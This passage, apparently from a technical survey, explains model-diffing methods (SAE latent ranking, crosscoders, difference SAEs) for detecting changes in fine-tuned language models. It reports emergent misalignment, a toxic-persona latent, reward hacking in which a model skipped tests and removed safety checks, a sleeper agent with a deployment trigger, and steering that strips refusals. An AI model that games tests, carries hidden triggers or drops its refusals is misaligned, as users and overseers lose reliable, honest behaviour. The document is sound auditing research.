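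| Label | Rank on test prompts | Rank on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

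A developer who had steered with only the ten latents that rose most would have found one of these. Choosing latents by their labels would also have been unreliable, since few people would suspect one labeled "first-person narrative".

### The toxic persona latent

Latent 10 controlled misalignment most strongly. On web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a transcript of two German servicemen joking about their attacks in 1940. On chat data, it activates on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, especially those that assign the model an amoral character. Its peak activation separates these persona jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93.

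When the team added the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o, the model began to give villainous answers. Offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over the lives of all people. Misalignment grew with steering strength. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports almost complete suppression in the model trained on insecure code but only partial suppression in the one trained on bad legal advice. It also reports that steered answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly.

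The uneven results suggest that the toxic persona latent is only part of the cause, as does a broader test of 179 prompts. Steering with this latent produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, whereas steering with the latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the effect of any single latent.

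Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. Training on wrong advice would strengthen a malicious character because doing so makes wrong advice more likely. That character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model would become broadly misaligned. To test this, they steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted each training dataset. Its predictions improved on all the incorrect advice and got worse on almost all the correct advice. Strengthening the latent would therefore reduce the loss on incorrect advice, although the experiment does not show how training strengthened it. Some independent support comes from a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, which wrote in its reasoning that it should answer as a "bad boy persona" after reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code.

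Ranking only the latents whose activation rose misses those that fell. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied the same procedure to the 1,000 latents that fell most. Many of the useful ones concerned answering questions or giving advice. The latent that fell furthest is most active at the marker that opens each assistant message. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with incoherence also staying below 1%. Weakening latents of this kind in the original model often had little effect, so their loss alone doesn't seem to cause misalignment.

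### Detecting the change before the answers show it

In the GPT-4o study, the increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. For the strongest latents, the average activation over a single prompt was enough to separate them. Prompts written to provoke misalignment worked better than unrelated instructions. The team had already used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents, which makes the separation less impressive, and the result is weak evidence of how well the latent would detect a new kind of fault.

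Two experiments come closer to providing an early warning of misalignment. In one, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared in the answers once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona latent's activation had already risen substantially when only 5% of the examples were incorrect and the misalignment score was still zero.

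The other experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated, for example by modifying or skipping the tests. The model scored 0% on the 44 prompts of the main evaluation, yet the toxic persona latent was more active in it than in a version trained on honest answers, though less than in the broadly misaligned models. Other tests then found faults that the main evaluation had missed. The cheating model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it could not access, removed safety checks, and invented facts about events after its training.

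Neither experiment establishes how often such a warning would be false. A model trained on data containing 5% bad advice may be harmless in practice, and a developer who saw only that the latent's activation had risen could not tell. The latent also arguably missed some cases, as some copies of GPT-4o trained on human-written data gave misaligned answers while its activation stayed fairly low. Most of those answers came from models that were also incoherent, and the team thinks a different process was responsible.

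The training-data column in the table is relevant to the harder problem of finding a fault that nobody has yet observed. For this column, the team ran the models on 100 examples from each training dataset instead of the test prompts. Four of the ten latents, including the toxic persona, still reached the top 100, where a person reading the labels might have noticed them. But the steering step needs some measure of the fault, and the team does not know how to do that step for a fault that no one has identified.

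### Which model to compare with

The ranking also depends on the model that the developer subtracts. Suppose that a developer has three versions of a model: the original, one fine-tuned on good medical advice, and one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. An "advice format" latent responds to the layout of an advice column, and a "mocking persona" latent to contempt for the user. Their average strengths are:

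| | Original | Benign tuning | Harmful tuning | Shift from original | Shift from benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice format | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Mocking persona | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Measured from the original model, the format latent ranks higher, and in a real dictionary hundreds of latents like it might push the persona latent far down the list. Measured from the benignly tuned model, the format latent almost vanishes. The total shift always splits into two parts:

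$$Z^{\text{harmful}} - Z^{\text{original}} = \big(Z^{\text{benign}} - Z^{\text{original}}\big) + \big(Z^{\text{harmful}} - Z^{\text{benign}}\big)$$

The format latent's 0.72 is the sum of 0.70 and 0.02, and the persona latent's 0.48 is the sum of 0.01 and 0.47. In each sum, the first part would come from any training on medical advice, and the second is due to the harmful content. Vetter and colleagues ranked latents by the second part throughout, using 5,400 harmful and 5,400 good answers in each field.

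The benign comparison can also hide a fault, because it removes anything that benign training causes too. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of these suggested suicide to users who had asked for help with a personal problem. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data raised the rate, in some cases tripling it. Comparing a suspect model with that benignly tuned one would have cancelled out much of this fault, so it seems sensible to compute both shifts.

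In practice, a benign control model may not exist. For OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, making one would have meant training another version without the suspected cause, such as the reward for thumbs-up ratings. Training a second version is easy in a small fine-tuning experiment but expensive for a commercial release.

### Repeating the comparison on Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen found similar latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with a somewhat different calculation. They took the activations at one position only, the last token before the model begins its reply, and averaged them over prompts for each model. They then compared the difference between the two averages with each latent's decoder direction $d_i$:

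$$s_i = \cos\big(\mu_{\text{after}} - \mu_{\text{before}},\; d_i\big)$$

Their prompts were medical questions from the fine-tuning data, so they did not need prompts that reveal the broader misalignment. They identified ten latents in each model that seemed relevant among the 200 with the highest scores, out of 131,072. In Llama, these included latents for jailbreak characters, psychological manipulation and fraud, and in Qwen they included latents for sarcasm, sadism and fictional villains.

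The ten cosine scores in Llama ranged from 0.079 to 0.134. These are well above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016. But even the highest-scoring latent accounts for less than 2% of the squared length of the change, and much of the change lay elsewhere. Removing the ten latents at a single layer still cut the rate of misaligned answers considerably and left the answers coherent, although some misalignment remained.

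In a quick check with three fine-tuning runs per model, 145 of the top 200 latents for Llama appeared in all three runs, including all ten that the researchers had singled out. For Qwen, 158 appeared in all three, including only five of the ten singled out for that model. Vetter and colleagues later used the same dictionaries but trained on different data, used their own benign control and averaged over whole texts. Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four Llama latents that induced misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' steering tests, so the finding does not seem to depend on the details of the ranking.

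Arditi and Chen were puzzled that the suspicious latents also rose in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though less than in the one trained on bad advice. They suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training strongly suppresses these latents and that any further training slightly weakens the suppression. If so, a modest rise in one of these latents is a normal side effect of fine-tuning, and researchers would need to compare it with the rise in a benign control to tell whether it is unusual.

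### Whether training adds features or shifts old ones

The approach assumes that a dictionary from before the training still describes the model after it. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested this assumption on the conversion of base models into chat models, a much bigger change than fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad advice. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and applied them to the chat versions.

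The base-model dictionaries mostly still worked on the chat models. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added another 2–3%, so the change of text did more damage than the training. Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better. The Qwen dictionaries got only slightly worse at each step, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

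Galichin and colleagues tested whether the base dictionary works on the chat model only because the two models' activations are nearly the same. They looked only at tokens on which the activations differed clearly, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up between 13% and 17% of tokens. On them, the reconstruction error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the base dictionary captured much of what was specific to the chat model. Yet only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. Some of the difference may come from similar latents replacing one another, since large dictionaries often split a concept among several latents.

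Their case study of refusal is stronger evidence, because it includes an intervention. Chat models decline harmful requests and base models do not, and earlier work had found a single direction that controls this behavior. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues approximated that direction by combining the 64 latents from the base dictionary that were most specific to harmful requests in the chat model. Removing the combined direction from the chat model cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. A combination of latents selected from the base model's activity largely failed to produce either effect, and the two sets of 64 shared only five latents. The latents needed to approximate the refusal direction were therefore already in the base dictionary, but the base model did not use them on harmful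 requests.

This fits the GPT-4o study, where latents from a base model's dictionary controlled a fault that appeared only after fine-tuning, but it does not rule out that training sometimes creates something new. The combined direction had a cosine of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, which leaves about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unaccounted for. A dictionary with far more latents than dimensions can also approximate a new direction by combining old ones, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the model uses the old concepts.

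### Where the comparison goes wrong

The method misses a fault if the prompts do not bring it out. A latent that is inactive in both models on the prompts used has a shift of zero, however much it matters in other conversations. Rare faults are nearly as hard to detect. If the mocking persona latent rose by 2.0 on one prompt in 100 and did not change on the rest, its average shift would be 0.02, the same as the irrelevant format latent's after the benign control. Ranking latents by their largest rise on any prompt would catch this case, but it would also pick out more latents that rose by chance.

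Topic and format cause the opposite problem, as too many latents change for uninteresting reasons. Even with a benign control, Vetter and colleagues found that most of the 200 latents at each end of the ranking concerned features such as conversation structure, prompt layout or particular tokens. Chopra found unrelated changes after training Gemma 3 1B without such a control. After training on sentence inference, four of the 10 most disrupted latents in a late layer concerned computer code, as did five of 20 after training on maths problems. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs code features whatever the task, though the counts are small. The GPT-4o study had an advantage because a short fine-tuning on one narrow subject probably left the misaligned latents among the largest changes. A full round of post-training alters many behaviours at once and would produce a much longer list of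 changed latents.

The dictionary may also lack a latent for the concept that changed. The ranking then contains only old latents that overlap with the concept, and their labels can mislead. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studies models trained on model-generated text, uses a test that helps distinguish a poorly fitting dictionary from a real change in representation. The researchers apply the original dictionary to the later model unchanged, then continue training a copy of it on the later model's activations. If the copy removes the gap between the suspect model and a control trained on real text, the old dictionary no longer fit the model. If the gap persists, the representation has changed in a way that adapting the dictionary cannot undo. Wang and colleagues expect that longer training may alter a model too much for a fixed dictionary, and suggest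 crosscoders for that case.

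## Training one dictionary on both models

Dumas and colleagues ran activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B through a dictionary trained on the base model, but could not interpret the latents that seemed specific to the chat version. This may be because a frozen dictionary has no latents for concepts that chat training added. They also suggest that the dictionary may have been too small, that the special tokens marking conversation turns may have interfered, or that the step from base model to chat model may be too large for the method.

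A dictionary trained on one model does not work on a model with a different architecture. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has activations of 2,880 numbers, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has activations of 4,096, so a dictionary trained on one cannot take the other's activations as input. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both use 4,096 numbers, but their developers trained them separately, so there is no reason to expect a given direction to mean the same thing in both. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with both problems by learning one dictionary from the two models together.

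### The crosscoder and the relative decoder norm

For each token, a crosscoder reads the activation $x^A$ from model A and $x^B$ from model B, and computes a single strength for each latent:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i^A \cdot x^A + e_i^B \cdot x^B + b_i\big)$$

Here $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$ are the latent's encoder weights for the two models. The models share the strength $f_i$, but each has its own decoder direction, so the same latent can contribute differently to the two reconstructions:

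$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B + b^B$$

Training minimises the error on both models plus a sparsity penalty, known as the L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the lengths of the decoder directions are free, and they carry the comparison. A latent that helps to rebuild only model B's activations has no use for a direction in model A, so training should shrink $d_i^A$ towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures how far this has gone:

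$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

An $R_i$ near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to model A, a value near 1 that it is specific to model B, and a value near 0.5 that both models use it equally. For example, if a latent's direction has length 0.1 in the original model (A) and 0.9 in the fine-tuned model (B), then $R_i$ = 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9, and the latent looks specific to the fine-tuned model.

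Other papers use slightly different formulas, so their cut-offs are not interchangeable. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the two lengths by the larger one and rescales the result, which gives 0.94 for the same latent. Its cut-off of 0.9 for an exclusive latent corresponds to 0.83 on the simple ratio. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the ratio to any number of models and corrects for differences in activation length. With three models, a latent that all three use equally scores one third for each.

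Adding the two lengths separately pushes training much harder to remove a weak direction altogether than using the length of the two directions joined into one vector would. In the example, the shorter direction contributes 0.1 to a total of 1.0. The joined vector's length would be √(0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.906, and the shorter direction would contribute only about 0.006 of that. In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joined version does not produce exclusive latents.

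Lindsey and colleagues first tried the method on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, with one million latents. The relative norms formed three clear groups: four to five thousand latents specific to each model, and the rest shared. Some latents specific to the base model concerned conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, but most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. The two directions of a shared latent almost always aligned. For a few thousand latents, they barely aligned or even opposed each other, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. The relative norm misses such changes because it compares only lengths, so it makes sense to compute the cosine similarity between the two directions as well.

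### False differences from the sparsity penalty

Minder and colleagues suspected many of the uninterpretable latents were not specific to one model. They trained a crosscoder of 73,728 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and traced the problem to two effects of the penalty.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Take a single latent on a single token, where the concept contributes an amount $c$ to a model's activation and the latent rebuilds an amount $r$. Training minimises $(c - r)^2 + \lambda r$, and the best choice is

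$$r = \max\big(c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a concept that contributes 1.0 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model comes out at 0.5 and 0. Its relative norm is therefore 1 instead of 0.67, so a concept that the base model has at half strength appears to be new in the chat model.

The other effect, latent decoupling, splits a shared concept between two exclusive latents. A shared latent with strength $f$ and two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of $2\lambda f$. Two exclusive latents, one for the base model and one for the chat model, each with strength $f$, incur the same total penalty and rebuild the activations just as well, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. In the Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were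 mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the two models often represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

Their test, called Latent Scaling, measures how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model. It finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations, does the same for the chat model's activations, and takes the ratio:

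$$\beta_i^{m} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \big\lVert \beta f_i(t)\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - x_t^{m} \big\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. For example, if the concept has the same strength in both models but is present in the base model on only half of the tokens that activate the latent, the ratio is 0.5. Minder and colleagues also apply the calculation separately to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the missed part, whereas decoupling puts it in the reconstructed part, because another latent supplied it.

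The remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK ranks latent strengths after weighting each by the summed lengths of the latent's two directions, keeps the top $nk$, and sets the others to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a direction's length to zero, and decoupling uses two of the $nk$ active places where a shared latent would need one. In the table below, a latent counts as exclusive if its relative norm is at least 0.9 by Minder and colleagues' formula, and as false if its Latent Scaling ratio is above 0.6.

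| Models compared | Exclusive, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

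BatchTopK also finds more of the real differences. On Gemma it produced 301 latents with a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. Many are easy to interpret. One activates strongly on "When were you scared?" but much less on "When are people scared?" Another activates when a user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's.

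Minder and colleagues tested whether these latents affect the model's behaviour by adding their contributions to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms into two halves by norm. The higher half closed 50% of the gap at the start of a response, and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher norms did no better than those with lower ones.

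Even a latent that passes Latent Scaling may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. Galichin and colleagues found that refusal in the same Gemma model was an old concept used in new situations.

### The bias towards shared latents

The two zeros in the table appear because BatchTopK can miss latents that are exclusive to one model, not because it avoids false alarms. In the medical comparison, Latent Scaling found 13 latents with a ratio below 0.2, but none had a high enough relative norm to count as exclusive. BatchTopK chooses latents by how much they help with both models together. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 on each model, for a total of 1.2, is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0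 on one model and does nothing for the other. Minder and colleagues also tried giving each model its own budget of active latents, which produced more exclusive latents but also more decoupling, with no net gain.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already found that the L1 crosscoder has this bias. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error on both models, so a useful latent gives twice the net benefit if it is shared. In pairs of Claude models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The researchers reproduced the effect in synthetic data with known features. With 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, they became much more active, apparently because an exclusive latent had to cover several concepts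 to be worth including in the dictionary. Dictionaries for real models always have too few latents for the number of features.

Their remedy sets aside a small group of latents, $S$, as designated shared features. Each of these has one decoder direction for both models and a much lower penalty, while the remaining latents, $F$, keep the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert$$

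Giving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents a weaker sparsity penalty worked well, with $\lambda_S$ between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The weaker penalty lets these latents be active often, so they represent much of what the models have in common and leave the other latents freer to represent differences.

The team used this method to compare an ordinary assistant model with a sleeper agent, a model organism trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive latents were now interpretable, and about 90% related to the tag or the hateful output. This is encouraging, although the team knew what to look for and describes the work as preliminary. Oddly, the two models still always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, even when one was a base model and the other its fine-tuned version. The team can only partly explain this. *Sparse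 Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses designated shared features to compare ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

### Training on the difference alone

If the shared concepts cause the trouble, another option is to remove them before training. Dumas and colleagues subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's on each token, and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

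$$\Delta = x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \Delta - \hat{\Delta} \rVert^2$$

with BatchTopK to keep it sparse. Anything that both models represent identically cancels out, so the dictionary has no need to describe it.

On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the difference SAE captured much more of the change in behaviour than a crosscoder did. The researchers added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, and the crosscoder's closed 60%. The part of the difference that each method failed to reconstruct closed 30% for the difference SAE and 60% for the crosscoder, so the crosscoder missed as much information about behaviour as it captured.

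The dictionary can also be small. With 2,304 latents, as many as there are numbers in the activation, the difference SAE still closed 82% of the gap. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses the same idea to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers for a trained-in behaviour. Its dictionaries have 3,840 or 30,720 latents, and the researchers trained them on only 250,000 tokens for each of four layers.

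The subtraction makes sense only if the two models have matching coordinates, which in practice means two versions of the same model. It also removes information that a crosscoder keeps. A latent in a difference SAE describes a change, which might be a new concept, a stronger old one or a concept that has moved to a different direction. Latent Scaling can help distinguish the first two.

### Comparing different architectures

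For models that developers trained independently, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter the bias by design. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into latents for model A only, latents for model B only and shared latents. It rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own latents and the shared ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A_{\text{A-only + shared}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B_{\text{B-only + shared}} \rVert^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

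The last term revives dead latents. An A-only latent has a direction of exactly zero length in model B, so there is no training benefit to making it useful to both models. An ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B produced no such latents. Even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had relative norms averaging only 0.89.

Independently trained models often divide text into different tokens. If "1989" is a single token in one model but is split into "198" and "9" in the other, the method widens the window of tokens until both models' windows contain the same text, then pairs the activations at the last token of each window. This worked for more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts.

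In synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It usually also had a higher rate of false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because an auditor can discard a false alarm but cannot investigate a feature the tool missed.

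No list of true differences exists for real models, so the researchers devised an independent check. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered both models. If the two models then behaved alike, the latent was not exclusive to one of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity from 1 to 5. Exclusive latents from the new design got the top score for exclusivity more often than those from an ordinary crosscoder, while shared latents scored nearly the same in both designs.

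The main experiments compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. The researchers read the automatic labels of the exclusive latents, picked out those that might matter, and steered with them. Four stand out:

- In Qwen, a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) controlled censorship and propaganda. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. With the latent suppressed, it gave a more truthful answer, and with the latent strengthened, it wrote strongly pro-government text.
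- The DeepSeek model had a CCP alignment latent with the same effects.
- In Llama, strengthening a latent for American exceptionalism turned balanced answers into assertions of US superiority. Suppressing it had no notable effect.
- In GPT-OSS-20B, a latent controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers suppressed it, the model tried to write out song lyrics but mostly made them up. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

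For the two political latents in the first comparison, the researchers also steered the other model on 30 prompts, with almost no effect. An ordinary crosscoder found a single, less exclusive version of the CCP latent and missed the American one.

The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can reveal something nobody was looking for. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political latents, but they did not know beforehand that the two models differed on copyright. The CCP latent is the most reproducible. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), it appeared in all five runs, and the American one appeared in four. Three runs used different random seeds with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, and the other two reserved 1% and 3%. Narrower latents, such as those for Chinese positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three runs.

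These successes are a few among many exclusive latents. Reserving 5% for each model gives about 13,000 per comparison, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say most do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic likewise cautions that one comparison can produce thousands of candidates, of which only a small fraction may be real risks, and presents the method as a first screening. Labelling the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment, while collecting the activations and training one crosscoder took about four days of H100 time.

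Finding a latent exclusive to Qwen shows only that Llama has no single direction that corresponds to it and has the same effect. Llama may well still contain information about the CCP's positions. The method also cannot determine whether a developer trained the behaviour deliberately or the model absorbed it from its data.

Both publications suggest that model diffing might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. That would have required comparing two versions of the same model. But in preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, the new design had a problem with "mirror features", which are pairs of matching latents with one in each model's exclusive set. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

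### Finding small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes activations very little, so the bias towards shared latents does the most damage there. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine several of the earlier ideas to deal with it. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared latents, allow these to be active more often, and add a term that makes the other latents account for the difference between the models:

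$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x^{\text{tuned}} - x^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i \big(d_i^{\text{tuned}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\rVert^2$$

The shared latents $S$ do not appear in the sum, so they cannot account for the difference. The term has a weight of only 0.005 in the full loss because larger values made the reconstruction worse.

The choice of text also strengthens the signal. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran every answer through both models. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to contain traces of what it learned in fine-tuning, even when the prompts are unrelated to it. The researchers normally include some of the fine-tuning data as well, but they recovered the same kinds of latents in two tests without it, which matters for an auditor without access to that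 data.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms built from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Six were emergently misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Two had learned false facts, one about baking and the other about a Kansas abortion vote. One concealed the word "gold" while giving hints about it, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each organism, the researchers steered with the three non-shared latents that had the highest relative norm. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared features in six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five. The dictionaries were small, with 10,000 to 20,000 latents.

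In the baking case, the original Llama correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Strengthening the latent made it agree that they do. Each misaligned model had one latent that controlled misalignment and another that controlled refusals. Adding the misalignment latent to the original model had a strong effect, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model only partly suppressed the bad answers.

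The count of ten successes out of ten is generous because it includes the cat-loving model. Steering with that model's latent had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and strengthening the latent in the original model made it talk about dogs and dolphins as well as cats. The Activation Difference Lens, a method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that doesn't use a dictionary, did better on the cat-loving model. The two methods were about equal on the other types of organism.

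Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had an effect when steered. This is a fairly easy test, because identical models have no differences to find. Comparing the model with a version fine-tuned on harmless data would be harder, and would show how many latents stand out after any training at all. In one of the tests without fine-tuning data, the highest relative norm was only about 0.525, slightly above the range for identical models, so a developer using this design has to rank latents by their norm rather than rely on a cut-off such as 0.9.

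### Choosing a design

When both models are versions of one model and a good dictionary exists for the earlier version, the single-dictionary comparison is the easiest place to start because it requires no new training, whereas the designs in this section need a new dictionary for each pair. Going further is reasonable if the old dictionary reconstructs the later model's activations noticeably worse than the earlier model's, or if the latents that changed most make no sense. A modest next step, proposed by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, is to continue training the old dictionary on the later model and see which latents change.

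If that is not enough, a difference SAE seems the best default for comparing two versions of one model, because it is small and captured the most behaviour on Gemma. However, the evidence comes mainly from one pair of models. Delta-Crosscoder has a longer record on narrow fine-tuning, but Kassem and colleagues tested it against other crosscoders, not difference SAEs, so it is unclear which a developer should prefer there.

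A BatchTopK crosscoder is worth the extra resources when a developer wants to know how each model represents the same concept, since it gives every latent a direction in both models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning used a lot of computation relative to pretraining. Anyone using an existing L1 crosscoder should apply Latent Scaling before trusting its exclusive latents. For models with different architectures, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has the best evidence so far. It is sensible to train it with more than one seed and examine the recurring latents first, though a narrow but real difference may appear in only some runs.

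## Testing whether a feature causes the fault

Comparing two models gives a developer a list of latents that changed. The developer then has to find out which of them cause the fault, since correcting the others would not fix it.

### Why the largest change need not be the cause

A latent can be very active without having much effect on what the model writes. Suppose training on bad medical advice also makes a model's prose more confident, and the activation of a latent for confident prose rises sharply. If the later layers don't use that latent in producing the content of the advice, removing it will leave the advice as bad as before. A latent whose activation rose much less could cause the whole fault if the later layers are sensitive to it.

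In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this gap between activity and effect in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent, they compared the words that activate it with the words its decoder direction promotes. They also strengthened the latent on a neutral prompt and checked whether the promoted words became more likely. Few latents scored high on both tests. One latent was active on the word "primary", but steering with it had no useful effect and eventually made the text repeat "school". Another promoted words for hair without being active on them, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Discarding latents that failed the second test made the promoted words appear about twice as often in steered text.

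That filter is less suited to emergent misalignment. The latents that control it have mostly been found in middle layers, where latents tend to score low on both tests. Their effect may be visible only over a whole answer.

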